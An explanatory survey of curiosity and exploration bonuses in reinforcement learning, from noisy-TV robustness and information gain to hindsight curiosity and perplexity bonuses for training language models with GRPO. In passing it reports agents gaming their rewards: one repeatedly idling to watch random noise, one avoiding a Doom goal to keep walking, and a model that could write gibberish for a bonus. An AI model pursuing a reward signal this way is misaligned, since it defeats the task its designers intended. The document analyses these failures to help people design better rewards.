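KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose an agent playing a code-breaking game thinks 16 codes are equally likely, and the answer to its guess leaves 4. The gain is log₂(16/4) = 2 bits. An answer that was equally likely under every code would leave the agent's beliefs unchanged, so the gain would be 0. In principle, then, noise adds nothing to the gain. But calculating the gain requires a probability for every possible explanation of the environment, which Elmoznino and colleagues point out is generally intractable.

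Information gain may also fade too quickly for some purposes. Bellemare and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, it is at most 1/pseudo-count. At a pseudo-count of 100, that limit is 0.01, while the square-root bonus would be 0.1. They combine this with an earlier proof that bonuses no larger than a multiple of 1/N can't guarantee nearly the best task reward. Elmoznino and colleagues treat information gain as the ideal, which is compatible with these results because they want an agent that has no task and learns its environment as fast as possible.

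Learning progress pays for improvement in prediction:

bonus = error before learning − error after learning

On the eight-channel television, the agent's error is 3 bits both before and after the update, so the bonus is 0. In an unfamiliar corridor, the error might fall from 5 bits to 4, for a bonus of 1. Learning progress also gives a bonus of 0 for cases that are still too hard to learn, which can include rare ones. If a predictor needs fifty examples of a rare disease before its error starts to fall, the agent earns no bonus for collecting the first forty-nine.

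The usual calculation takes a lot of computing power because the system has to update its predictor and then measure the error again. Two recent methods try to reduce the computing power needed.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, train a second network to estimate the error that the previous version of the predictor would have made. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, pays

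bonus = estimated old error − current error

where both errors are logarithms of the mean squared error. On pure noise, the estimate should match the current error on average, so the bonus averages out to zero. The method needs two networks, which is usually cheaper than a group of disagreeing predictors.

Hou and colleagues prove that the bonus is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and, under further assumptions, that one is zero exactly when the other is. They also describe the bonus as a monotone indicator of information gain, meaning that a larger bonus corresponds to more learning. Their theorem does not establish this, because a large bonus could still accompany a small gain.

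In their simplest experiment, a handwritten 0 always led to the same 0, and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The bonus for both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. A recent method related to the reachability bonus, which scores how far an image is from those in memory, kept giving a larger bonus for the random digits.

Hou and colleagues then counted how many of 2,176 positions an agent visited in a three-room maze, averaged over ten runs. With a wall of random pixels in the middle room, agents using Learning Progress Monitoring visited 1,434 positions, more than with any other method. They also visited the most, 1,340, when standing idle replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. In the maze without noise, agents using the memory-based bonus visited the most, 1,276, while the reported averages imply about 1,269 for Learning Progress Monitoring.

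Their test on MountainCar, in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, shows the cost of robustness more clearly. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and measured the share that each agent visited. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and returned a random observation. These are averages over five runs, with standard deviations:

| Bonus | Bins visited without noise | Bins visited with noise |
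| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% ± 9.1 | 67.0% ± 14.6 |
| Disagreement | 91.2% ± 2.0 | 61.0% ± 5.0 |
| Distance from memory | 82.2% ± 13.6 | 53.5% ± 10.5 |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% ± 14.5 | 28.0% ± 10.1 |
| Prediction error | 90.9% ± 5.1 | 12.8% ± 3.2 |

Prediction error went from one of the best bonuses without noise to the worst with it. Learning Progress Monitoring's score dropped the least, but its six-point lead over disagreement in the noisy version could easily be chance, given five runs and so much variation. Without noise, it was clearly worse than disagreement. A designer who knows the environment is predictable would do better with one of the older signals.

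Learning Progress Monitoring had the best score in four of six comparisons on Atari games. The noisy versions of these games again replaced the view with a random photograph when the agent stood idle. In Space Invaders, this noise reduced Learning Progress Monitoring's score by 3.9%, while the score of the method that had done best on the ordinary version fell to zero.

### Surprise in a noisy code-breaking game

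Elmoznino and colleagues avoid updating the predictor at all. They use in-context learning, which is the ability of some networks to predict better as they receive more observations as input, without any change to their weights. They first train such a network on many randomly generated environments and then freeze it. To score an observation, they compare the network's later predictions with and without it:

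bonus = sum over later observations of [log p(later observation | full history) − log p(later observation | history with this one hidden)]

If the network gives a later observation a probability of 0.5 with the full history and 0.25 with an earlier observation hidden, the bonus for that earlier observation is 1 bit. Hiding the observation creates a counterfactual history in which the agent never saw it. The system can't calculate the bonus until the attempt is over, because the bonus depends on everything that comes after the observation.

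Elmoznino and colleagues also tested a learning-progress bonus, which measures how much better the network would predict the same observation if it came up again. Both bonuses approach the true information gain over long histories, but only when the result of an action doesn't depend on the current state. This condition holds for a program that sends notes to a human coder if the coder judges each note separately, but not for a robot in a maze, because what the robot sees after moving forward depends on where it was. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that in environments like the maze, no reward calculated from finitely many of the network's predictions matches information gain every time.

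Their main experiments used Mastermind, a game in which the agent guesses a hidden code of coloured pegs. After each guess, it learns how many pegs have the right colour in the right place and how many have the right colour anywhere. In the ordinary game, surprise worked nearly as well as training directly for the task. The noisy version added an "evil" colour, which was different in each game and never appeared in the hidden code. Whenever a guess contained the evil colour, the game replaced the pegs of that colour with random colours before giving feedback.

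An agent that keeps guessing the evil colour gets feedback that is hard to predict but reveals little about the code. Agents trained on surprise did worse than agents that guessed at random, while both alternatives to surprise still performed well. The same thing happened to agents trained on surprise in Alchemy, a game about finding out what potions do to stones, when one type of stone produced random results.

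One weakness of the measurement in the noisy games is that the frozen network that supplied the bonus also scored the outcome, using the probability it gave to the correct code. A separate experiment on measuring an unknown function avoided this problem by scoring the results with an exact calculation. Its noise formed a checkerboard, so the agent could choose quiet or noisy places to measure. As training on surprise continued, the agent's bonus rose, but its measurements became less useful and ended up worse than random ones.

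All of this requires a predictor that gives good probabilities. Elmoznino and colleagues trained theirs on random behaviour, and they warn that its predictions may get worse on the unusual histories that a curious agent collects. They also note that large general-purpose models often have poorly calibrated probabilities, so the results may not carry over to an off-the-shelf language model.

### Rare events and actions that seldom work

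A designer who can list the events that matter doesn't need a general measure of novelty. Justesen and Risi (2018), in *Automated Curriculum Learning by Rewarding Temporally Rare Events*, listed 26 events in the shooting game Doom, such as moving one unit, picking up a medical kit or killing an enemy with a particular weapon. Each time an event happens, the agent earns

reward = 1 / max(average occurrences per game, 0.01)

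The average covers the last 100 games. An event that happens 50 times a game earns 0.02 each time, and one that happened once in the last 100 games earns the maximum of 100. An event that happens at its usual rate therefore earns about 1 per game, whether it is rare or common. The system needs only a short record of how often each event occurred, but someone has to write the code that detects the events.

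Justesen and Risi trained agents on this reward alone and compared them with agents that learned from the game's own score. In a room with an acid floor, where the aim was to survive, the rare-event agent scored 1,261 on average and the ordinary agent scored 399. In a corridor full of enemies, the rare-event agent scored 40 and the ordinary agent scored 0. In an open battle, the ordinary agent did slightly better (4,611 against 4,062), but the difference could be due to chance.

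The ordinary agent had learned to walk straight to the most powerful weapon, a plasma gun. When the researchers left only one type of weapon on the map, the rare-event agent won in four of five versions, for example by 3,750 to 1,025 with chainsaws. It lost the version with only plasma guns.

These results come from one training run per method in each setting. The researchers tested each trained agent 100 times, which shows how much its score varied between games but not whether a second training run would produce an equally good agent. They also used the game score to choose which saved copy of the agent to test, so the results depended partly on the task reward.

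That choice mattered in one maze, where picking up a suit of armour was the goal and ended the game. The rare-event agent learned to find the armour, then began to avoid it and kept walking. The formula can reward walking more than reaching the armour. If recent games averaged 30 units of movement, an agent that walks 90 units earns 3, while an agent that picks up the armour in every game earns 1 for it each time. Justesen and Risi suspect that the agent would have returned to the armour as movement became common and armour rare, and that it might then have alternated between the two.

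Seurin, Strub and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Do What Doesn't Matter*, reward actions that seldom have any effect. "Move forward" nearly always changes something, but "pick up" works only next to an object. They track U, the number of times the agent has tried an action, and E, the number of times it had an effect. When the action changes the state, the agent earns

bonus = [(η^(1 − E/U) − 1) / (η − 1)] / √N

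where N counts visits to the new state in the current attempt and η controls how strongly the bonus favours rarely effective actions. With η = 10 and N = 1, an action that works 90% of the time earns 0.03 and one that works 2% of the time earns 0.95. The count N discourages the agent from picking up and dropping the same ball all day.

Seurin and colleagues define an action's effect counterfactually, as the difference from what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. But their calculation only compares the states before and after the action, which gives the same answer when nothing else in the room changes. If a screen flickers at the right moment, "pick up" appears to work even when there is nothing to pick up. They acknowledge that noise affects their method.

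In a simple grid world with keys, locked doors and balls, an agent with this bonus and no task reward fetched the key, opened the locked room and picked up the ball in 7% of attempts. Agents with a count bonus, random network distillation or a bonus for large changes of state did so in less than 0.6%. Seurin and colleagues also filled rooms with balls to test whether the agent would stay and keep interacting with them. Every method performed worse, but only theirs still reached the exit consistently in the most crowded version.

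### Varied outputs and curiosity

People who work with language models often use "exploration" to mean drawing more varied text from the same model, for instance by making unlikely words more probable. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that this isn't curiosity. They call a system curious only if it predicts how its environment will respond to its actions, improves those predictions from what it observes during the task, and chooses actions because it expects them to improve its predictions. The improvement must also last after the observations have left the system's context window (the text it can take in at once). For open-ended work, they say the system should also choose its own questions.

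The paper's example is a system that investigates a new material. The system is only sampling if it generates many different hypotheses and tests them in any order. It is curious if it works out what each hypothesis predicts, runs the experiment that would best tell them apart, and uses the result to plan the next one.

Amayuelas and colleagues accept that a language model's predictions improve as observations build up in its input. But they argue that the model doesn't choose its actions to bring about this improvement, and loses it once the observations are no longer in its input. They describe the in-context agents of Elmoznino and colleagues as progress on choosing actions, but not on keeping what the agent learns.

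This disagreement is partly about how to define a word. The paper's definition follows the tradition of Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of its authors, who introduced learning-progress rewards in 1991. A strict reading of it would exclude a plain visit count, which predicts nothing but can still be useful. Amayuelas and colleagues also concede that varied sampling can make a search more robust.

A bonus for varied text can rise while the system learns nothing about its environment, so a designer should measure learning separately. One suggested test is whether the system's predictions improve after it makes observations, and improve more than those of a copy that didn't receive them. Another is whether the system tends to choose the more informative of two equally useful actions, and stops doing so when the designer removes the bonus.

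The definition doesn't specify which signal to use. Amayuelas and colleagues report that prediction error worked best in WorldLLM, a system that revises written hypotheses about its environment. They report that a learning-progress bonus did worse because it was hard to estimate. Learning progress is the difference between two errors, so chance variation in either can hide a small improvement.

### Matching the signal to the rare case

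The table combines the experimental results with what the formulas imply.

| Signal | Rare case it finds | Noise that fools it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count | A state or action the agent has seldom met | Noise that never repeats exactly |
| Pseudo-count | An image unlike earlier ones | Noise that the density model keeps treating as new |
| Prediction error | An event whose consequences the agent can't yet predict | Anything unpredictable, even a television with a few familiar channels |
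| Random network distillation | An image unlike those the predictor has trained on | A stream of unfamiliar images |
| Reachability | A place many steps from anything in memory | Random images that seem far from everything in memory |
| Disagreement | A case with too few examples for the models to agree | Any noise early in training, before the models settle on the same average |
| Information gain | An observation that rules out explanations | None if the calculation is exact, but approximations can mistake noise for information |
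| Learning progress | A case the agent is getting better at predicting | Chance changes in the measured error |
| Rare-event reward | A listed event that has seldom happened lately | Listed events that happen by luck |
| Reward for seldom-effective actions | An object that responds only to a particular action | Random changes that coincide with an action |

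## Rewarding what could have been learned by acting differently

All of these signals score what the agent has already seen, so an agent can score well and still miss something important that another choice would have taught it. Viteri and colleagues propose that one policy explores at least as well as another if its record can be used to reproduce the record the other would have collected.

For example, suppose the hospital can send 100 notes to a human coder whose answer to a given note never changes. Policy A sends all 100 notes and policy B sends the 50 longest. Anyone who has A's record and knows B's rule can reconstruct B's record by copying the coder's answers for those 50 notes. A's record can't be reconstructed from B's, which contains nothing about the other 50 notes. In the paper's terms, A strictly dominates B.

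Random events need to match only in their probabilities, not one by one. If everyone knows that the coder flips a fair coin to decide how to code vague notes, then someone who never sent those notes can flip a coin too. Noise that follows a known rule therefore adds nothing to a record, since anyone can generate it.

### The test in symbols

Call each way the environment might work a world. The agent doesn't know which world it is in. Write K(π, t, Q) for the probabilities of the different records that policy π could have after t steps in world Q. A decoder G is a rule, which may include coin flips, for turning one record into another. It has to be the same rule in every world, because whoever uses it doesn't know the world either. The error in using π's record to imitate that of another policy ρ is

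error(t, n) = smallest achievable over decoders G of [largest over worlds Q of distance(G applied to K(π, t, Q), K(ρ, n, Q))]

The distance is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same record. Policy π explores at least as well as ρ if, for every n, this error approaches 0 as t grows.

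So π may take longer than ρ, but it must eventually allow someone to imitate any finite stretch of ρ's record as accurately as they like. Both policies start from the beginning, so the test also counts chances the agent has permanently lost.

A policy explores completely if it passes this test against every other policy, but sometimes no policy can. Suppose there are two unknown bits and the agent can read only one of them, once. If it reads the first bit with probability s, the error is (1 − s)/2 for a policy that always reads the first bit and s/2 for one that always reads the second. Choosing each bit with equal probability makes both errors 0.25, and no reward can remove the trade-off between them.

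### An alarm and a random display

The paper's main example is the machine with the random display. It also has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with it. If it inspects, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display stays off. If it plays, the display stays on, and each button press shows a digit that depends on the button and a colour that depends on a coin flip. The agent can hear the alarm either way.

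Inspecting strictly dominates playing. An inspector's record contains the startup answer and everything the alarm did, and a decoder can generate the display's outputs by flipping coins. But no decoder can get the startup answer from a player's record. After 1,000 silent steps, the alarm might be due on the next step or might never ring, and the record looks the same in both cases. The decoder must guess the same way in both, so its error is at least 1/2 in one of them. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the alarm could always be due later.

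Several standard bonuses nevertheless make playing the best choice.

The machine can produce four observations. After inspecting, the agent sees the same one almost every time, so it earns at most about 20.4 from a count bonus over 100 steps. If it instead plays and always presses the same button, it sees three observations often and earns about 30. Viteri and colleagues prove that in any run of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises this bonus skips the inspection.

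With a surprise bonus, the agent earns 1 bit from the random colour each time it uses the display. It also earns more from the alarm if it hasn't inspected. If there is a 1/2 chance that the alarm never rings and a 1/4 chance that it rings at the first opportunity, the first alarm signal is worth an average of 0.81 bits to an agent that used the display and 0.5 bits to one that inspected. The surprise bonus therefore partly rewards the agent for staying ignorant. Every policy that maximises the bonus skips the inspection, whatever the discount rate (how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one).

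Empowerment rewards an agent for being able to influence what it observes later. An agent that plays can choose the next digit, which is worth 1 bit at each use of the display. An agent that inspects has switched the display off and can't influence anything. The problem here is that the playing agent learns nothing by controlling the digit, not that the digit is noisy.

Other rewards for variety fail in separate small examples where one action reveals an unknown bit. An agent rewarded for spreading its time evenly over states never takes that action. Under the maximum occupancy principle, which rewards varied actions and varied consequences, the agent takes it a third of the time. DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need") rewards an agent for developing skills that an observer can tell apart, and the agent takes the action at most half the time.

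### Learning less while changing beliefs more

Viteri and colleagues tested two rewards for changes in belief, which might be expected to avoid these problems because known noise doesn't change beliefs about the world. Both rewards give inspection the highest score in the alarm example, but they fail on another example.

Suppose there are 16 equally likely worlds, one for each string of four bits. The agent can learn all four bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. The absolute reward adds up the size of every change in probability.

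If the agent learns everything at once, the true string's probability rises from 1/16 to 1, a change of 15/16. The other fifteen strings each lose 1/16, which adds another 15/16. The total change is 1.875.

If the agent learns one bit at a time, the first bit rules out eight strings. Each of those loses 1/16 in probability and each of the remaining eight gains 1/16, for a total change of 1 in absolute value. The second bit rules out four of the remaining eight, and the four losses and four gains of 1/8 also total 1. The third bit adds another 1, so the agent earns 3 in total for learning less.

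These are the totals without discounting:

| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits in turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier (squared changes in probability) | 0.9375 | 0.4375 |
| Absolute changes in probability | 1.875 | 3 |
| Hellinger (squared changes in the square root of probability) | 1.5 | 1.76 |

The absolute and Hellinger rewards count every change in belief, even if later changes reverse it. With information gain and the Brier reward, the total depends, on average, only on the beliefs at the start and end, so an agent can't earn more by reaching the same final beliefs in smaller steps.

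Mild discounting doesn't fix the problem. If each reward counts for 90% as much as one a step earlier, the absolute reward for three bits is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, still well above 1.875. Testing this reward only on the alarm would not have revealed the problem.

### When information gain is enough

Viteri and colleagues prove that, for both information gain and the Brier reward, a strict improvement in exploration always raises the total expected reward. This holds when there are finitely many worlds, the agent initially gives each a nonzero probability, and rewards are not discounted. Under the same conditions, if some available policy explores completely, the policies that maximise the reward are exactly those that explore completely.

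The proof assumes that even the least likely world has some fixed probability above zero. If that probability is 1/16 and a decoder has an average error of 0.001, its error in any single world is at most 0.016. So a reward that makes the average error small also makes the worst error small.

The alarm breaks this link because it has infinitely many possible delays, with probabilities that shrink toward zero. As the silence goes on, an agent that skipped the inspection becomes nearly certain that the alarm will never ring, and its average uncertainty falls toward zero. Without discounting, every policy therefore collects the same expected total of 2 bits, so information gain rewards inspecting and playing equally. With any discount, or a fixed number of steps, inspecting earns more because the agent learns more at the start.

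They also construct a score that works for any set of worlds. It uses an infinite list of target records that together approximate everything any policy could collect in a finite time. Each policy loses points in proportion to its eventual error on each target:

score = 1 − (weighted sum of the errors), with positive weights that add up to 1

Any strict improvement reduces at least one error and increases none, so the score goes up. The weights matter when no policy explores completely, because they determine which gaps the agent should accept.

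No algorithm can calculate this score for every policy. Suppose a policy waits while it runs a computer program, and presses a button to reveal an unknown bit only if the program stops. The policy's score depends on whether the program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program. An algorithm might still calculate the score for a restricted set of policies.

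All these results describe policies that maximise the reward exactly, so they show what a reward encourages but not which policy an agent will learn in training. They also take the list of possible worlds as given. AI systems wrote the computer-checked versions of the proofs that accompany the paper. Checking the proofs this way can't show that the formulas match the rewards other researchers published, so someone has to verify that separately.

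### A planning study with mixed results

Viteri and colleagues also tested a practical version of the idea on 22 small planning problems. Each had four or eight possible worlds, two actions and two observations, and the agent could act three times. They computed the policies from the known probabilities, without any training.

The new method chose the policy with the smallest average error in imitating all 128 possible three-step plans. The researchers then measured each policy's worst error over all 32,768 possible four-step plans, which they hadn't used to choose the policies. The new method's worst error was lower than the Brier reward's in 18 problems, equal in two and higher in two.

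A further comparison makes this result look less decisive. For each problem, the researchers looked for a policy that earned at least as much Brier reward as the new method's but minimised the largest three-step error instead of the average. This alternative won on 15 of the 22 problems, lost on six and tied on one. Minimising imitation error seems useful here, but how the errors are combined matters a lot.

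"Winning" also means less than the original criterion implies, because in 21 of those 22 pairs neither policy's record could exactly reproduce the other's. Each policy had therefore learned something the other had missed.

Another test asked whether a policy could reproduce six fixed three-step records to within an error of 0.02. The policies could take more steps than the records they were imitating:

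| Method | Problems passed with four steps | Problems passed with five steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest average imitation error | 4 of 22 | 14 of 22 |
| Smallest maximum imitation error | 4 of 22 | 16 of 22 |
| Brier reward | 6 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Information gain | 5 of 22 | 8 of 22 |
| Count bonus | 3 of 22 | 5 of 22 |
| Random actions | 1 of 22 | 4 of 22 |

The researchers designed the main comparisons after looking at the problems, so the results are exploratory. An earlier benchmark had a pass mark fixed in advance, which required an improvement over both information gain and the Brier reward. The imitation method failed it, with no wins, five ties and five losses against the Brier reward on ten problems. The researchers don't claim that their method is better in general.

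### Explaining an outcome in hindsight

Comparing every possible record is infeasible for an agent that learns from video images. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) addresses the smaller problem of keeping the prediction-error bonus without rewarding noise.

Suppose someone bets that a hidden dice roll is a 6 and loses. She couldn't have predicted this, but afterwards she can deduce that the die showed a number from 1 to 5, which explains the loss. Someone who didn't know the rules couldn't make that deduction, and might learn something from another bet. So the exploration bonus should depend on how well the agent can explain an outcome afterwards.

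The method uses three networks. A generator looks at the situation, the action and the outcome, and produces a list of 256 numbers, z, which should play the part of the dice roll. A reconstructor then tries to reproduce the outcome from the situation, the action and z. A critic checks whether z gives away anything about the situation or the action. The bonus is

bonus = (1/λ) × reconstruction error + log[p(z | situation, action) / p(z)]

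where λ sets the balance between the terms. Training adjusts the generator and reconstructor to make this quantity small, while the policy looks for places where it is still large.

The log term stops the generator from simply copying the outcome into z. If z were a copy, the reconstructor would always be right, the bonus would vanish and the agent would have no reason to explore. If z has to be independent of the situation and the action, it should contain only what nobody could have predicted. Jarrett and colleagues support this with reasoning, and don't report an experiment that removes the term from the networks' training. They do report that removing it from the policy's bonus made little difference, because it was already close to zero.

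If λ is small enough, the bonus is provably at least as large as the gap (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the true probabilities of the outcomes and the model's. If the networks can represent the environment perfectly, the bonus falls to zero once they have learned it, whereas an ordinary prediction error would remain as large as the noise.

The method is only loosely counterfactual. It treats each outcome as a fixed function of the situation, the action and a hidden random factor, z. In principle, such a model could be used to work out what a different bet would have won on the same roll, but Jarrett and colleagues say they aren't interested in such questions and use z only with the action the agent actually took.

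In the alarm example, suppose an agent trains on many such machines, each with its own delay. The method should learn to treat the display's colours as chance and stop rewarding the agent for seeing them. But the result of an inspection is just as unpredictable beforehand, so z would capture that too, and a fully trained system would give no reward for inspecting, even though inspecting is useful.

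### Mazes and games with added noise

Jarrett and colleagues added hindsight to BYOL-Explore, which rewards errors in predicting a compressed version of future images. They first compared the two methods in a small maze with four checkpoints, using three training runs per method and no task reward. Without noise, both methods reached all four checkpoints. When the blocks in the maze moved at random, BYOL-Explore rarely got past the first two checkpoints, while the hindsight version still explored the whole maze.

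In the hardest version, the agent could cover its view with random pixels by choosing to do nothing. The agent trained with BYOL-Explore chose to do nothing over and over. Random network distillation, which doesn't predict the future, also did much worse than before. The hindsight version did as well as it had without noise.

They then used Montezuma's Revenge with "sticky actions", a standard way of adding noise in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Guided only by the bonus, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress, while the hindsight version found most of the rooms. In the ordinary game, which has little noise to remove, the two found about the same number of rooms.

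An agent can find a room without learning to reach it reliably, though. With sticky actions, the hindsight version found about 25% fewer rooms, but its average game score fell by about 75%. The room count includes every room the agent entered at any point in training. The researchers' explanation is that sticky actions also make the game harder to survive, so the agent can discover later rooms while spending most of its time in the early ones. For someone who cares about rare cases, the score is probably the more useful measure.

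In Bank Heist, a game about robbing banks in a series of cities, the agent that received both the task reward and the hindsight bonus scored almost 20,000 points after 1.2 million training steps, compared with 2,000 for the agent that received only the bonus. By 3 million steps, the bonus-only agent had overtaken it. Jarrett and colleagues suggest that the task reward encouraged the agent to stay in each city and rob more banks, whereas the bonus alone encouraged it to survive and move on to new cities. The order reversed again with sticky actions, so the best mix of the two rewards seems to depend on fine details of the game.

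The hindsight version also did better in most of ten difficult Atari games with sticky actions, but with only one training run per game.

The main practical risk is that z holds the wrong amount of information. If z is too small to capture the noise, the agent will still get a bonus for some of it, and if z captures too much, the bonus will disappear before the agent has learned the environment. In Montezuma's Revenge, the reconstruction error fell almost to zero, and z still seemed to contain a little predictable information. Neither problem stopped the agent from exploring.

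### What each member of a team adds

Aydeniz and colleagues designed Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood rewards to credit each robot for what it adds to the team's exploration. The reward is based on comparing the robot's current observation with its previous one while holding its teammates' observations fixed.

The system needs to estimate how likely each of these observations is. A network with fixed random weights first compresses every robot's observation into four numbers, and the system joins these into one list for the whole team. It compares this list with the lists stored in its memory and finds the distance to one of the nearest, such as the third nearest. It does the same for the altered list, which contains the robot's previous observation, and keeps the larger distance as a radius. Finally, it counts how many of that robot's own remembered observations lie within this radius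 of its present observation (n₁) and of its previous one (n₂):

difference = ψ(n₁ + 1) − ψ(n₂ + 1)

bonus = log(1 + e^(−difference)), up to a maximum of 5

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm for large numbers. This is the negated version of the reward. If a robot moves from a familiar place (n₂ = 9) to an unfamiliar one (n₁ = 2), it earns 1.56. If it moves the other way, it earns 0.23.

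If a robot's view doesn't change, the counts are equal and it earns log 2, or 0.69, per step. It can therefore earn more by staying still than by crossing familiar ground, even though it may need to cross that ground to reach somewhere new. Over an 80-step episode, a robot with an unchanging view would collect about 55 without exploring anything.

The calculation also prevents less duplicated work than it is meant to. Teammates' observations affect the radius, but the counts include only the robot's own memories. If a teammate has already searched a crater, that visit doesn't count against a robot that goes there for the first time.

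The experiments were still encouraging. Aydeniz and colleagues simulated teams of rovers that earned a task reward only if enough of them observed a target at the same time. They compared the new reward with a bonus for each rover's own varied observations, running each method ten times. With two targets and teams of six to ten, rovers with the individual bonus earned moderate scores and those with the new reward did better. With one distant target and teams of three to six, every rover had to be there at the same time. Rovers with the individual bonus failed, while those with the new reward learned the task. Maps of their movements also showed less crowding.

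The new reward also did better in three games where three agents cooperated against an opponent. Adding the individual bonus to the new reward often sped up learning, but helped less when the rovers had only one target.

It is hard to tell how much the counterfactual comparison contributed. In the rover tasks, the researchers multiplied the new reward by the target's value when a rover came within range, which builds knowledge of the task into the bonus. They describe this step for the new reward and the mixture but not for the individual bonus alone. They didn't compare the new reward with other methods designed for teams, or test it without the teammates' observations.

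Larger teams may also be a problem. Ten rovers already produce a list of 40 numbers, and Aydeniz and colleagues warn that estimates based on distances between such lists become less accurate as the team grows.

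## Adding a novelty bonus when training a language model

A language model explores by writing several answers to the same question. Reinforcement learning suits mathematics and programming, where a simple rule can check the answers. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe two common rules. One compares the final answer with a known solution, and the other runs the model's code against a set of tests. A task reward based on such a rule is called a verifiable reward, and it is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

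### How rare solutions disappear

Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of rollouts, often eight, for one question, and GRPO scores each rollout against the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Training raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. If one rollout in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and that of each wrong one is −0.38, so a single success has a large effect. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

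Suppose the only approach that solves a question appears in 1% of the model's rollouts. A group of eight rollouts would miss it 92% of the time (0.99⁸). Returning to the question helps, but training runs don't do that often. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, trained a model on about 17,000 maths questions, using 256 per step for 300 steps. With eight rollouts each time, that comes to about 36 rollouts per question, which would still miss the approach 70% of the time.

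Training can also eliminate rare approaches to questions the model already solves. Suppose 60% of rollouts reach the right answer by a standard method and 1% reach it by an unusual one. The checker gives both the same reward, so training reinforces the standard method about 60 times as often. Because probabilities add up to 1, the standard method can displace the unusual one even if the unusual one never fails. The harm appears only later, on a question that the standard method can't solve.

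### Why accuracy can rise while pass@k stalls

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. Researchers usually estimate it by collecting n answers, counting the c correct ones, and calculating

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With one correct answer out of 64, pass@8 is 12.5%. Pass@1 is the same as average accuracy.

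Before training, a model taking a hypothetical two-question test solves one question in 50% of attempts and the other in 1%, so its average accuracy is 25.5% and its average pass@256 is 96%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second, so its accuracy rises to 45% but its pass@256 falls to 50%.

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, found a milder version of this on 60 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. They compared a 7-billion-parameter model before and after further reinforcement learning, allowing up to 640 attempts per problem. The training improved pass@1 but not pass@k. It also made some previously unsolvable problems solvable, while the model lost the ability to solve others.

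A high pass@k can partly reflect lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 640 random guesses would include the right answer 47% of the time. Models don't guess at random, and when Deng and colleagues read a sample of outputs, they found valid reasoning behind most of the correct answers. Still, pass@k with a large k is hard to interpret unless someone reads the solutions.

### Paying for surprising wording

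Dai and colleagues first tried a count bonus, sorting similar answers into buckets and counting the answers in each. Most answers landed in the same few buckets, so the counts barely distinguished one line of reasoning from another.

They replaced the count with a bonus based on perplexity, which measures how improbable the model finds its own text:

bonus = −(average log-probability of the answer's tokens)

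If each token in an answer had a probability of 90%, the answer gets a bonus of about 0.1. If each had a probability of 74%, the bonus is about 0.3. The bonus needs no extra network because the model already calculates these probabilities.

A model could collect this bonus by writing gibberish, so Dai and colleagues cap it at a third of the size of the task reward:

total reward = task reward + weight × min(|task reward| / 3, bonus)

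How much a wrong answer can earn depends on its task reward. If that is 0, the cap is 0 too, and wrong answers get no bonus. The proof in the paper's appendix uses 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, which gives these totals when the weight is 1:

| Answer | Task reward | Bonus before the cap | Total reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, familiar wording | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Right, surprising wording | 1 | 0.9 | 1.33 |
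| Wrong, familiar wording | −1 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Wrong, surprising wording | −1 | 0.9 | −0.67 |

A wrong answer always gets a lower reward than a right one, and confident wrong answers get the lowest rewards, as Dai and colleagues intend. An ordinary entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading probability over many next tokens, can't single out confident mistakes because it doesn't depend on which token the model picks. The cap on the bonus also limits the incentive to write gibberish. An answer reaches the cap once the typical probability of its tokens falls to about 72%, and stranger wording doesn't increase the bonus further.

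Anyone who implements this should use the main text's formula. The appendix multiplies the task reward by the cap setting instead of dividing by it. With the published setting of 3, the appendix's formula would allow a bonus of up to 3, enough to turn a wrong answer's −1 into a positive reward. The proof assumes a setting below 1.

The cap doesn't solve a second problem. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so when all eight answers are wrong, the size of the bonus hardly matters. Suppose seven wrong answers earn −0.9 and one with slightly odder wording earns −0.8. The odd one has an advantage of 2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would have. In the 92% of groups that contain no success, the model trains toward whichever wrong answer earned the largest novelty bonus, as strongly as it would toward a lone correct one. That might lead it to the missing approach, or just to stranger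 mistakes. Leaving out the division would keep the bonus's effect small in these groups.

### What the perplexity bonus achieved

Dai and colleagues tested the bonus on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. Average accuracy over four maths benchmarks rose from 48.2% with plain GRPO to 50.6%. On the 2024 AIME problems, accuracy rose from 20.8% to 23.3% and pass@16 from 41.9% to 48.5%. In the text, they report a gain of about 8 points in pass@16, but the gain in their table is 6.6 points, or two problems out of 30.

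The smaller gains are unreliable, because a second table that should cover the same two models gives some different figures. For the 2025 AIME problems, the gain in pass@16 is 3.3 points in one table and 1.1 in the other. For AMC, an easier competition, one table shows a gain of 0.4 points and the other a loss of 1.9.

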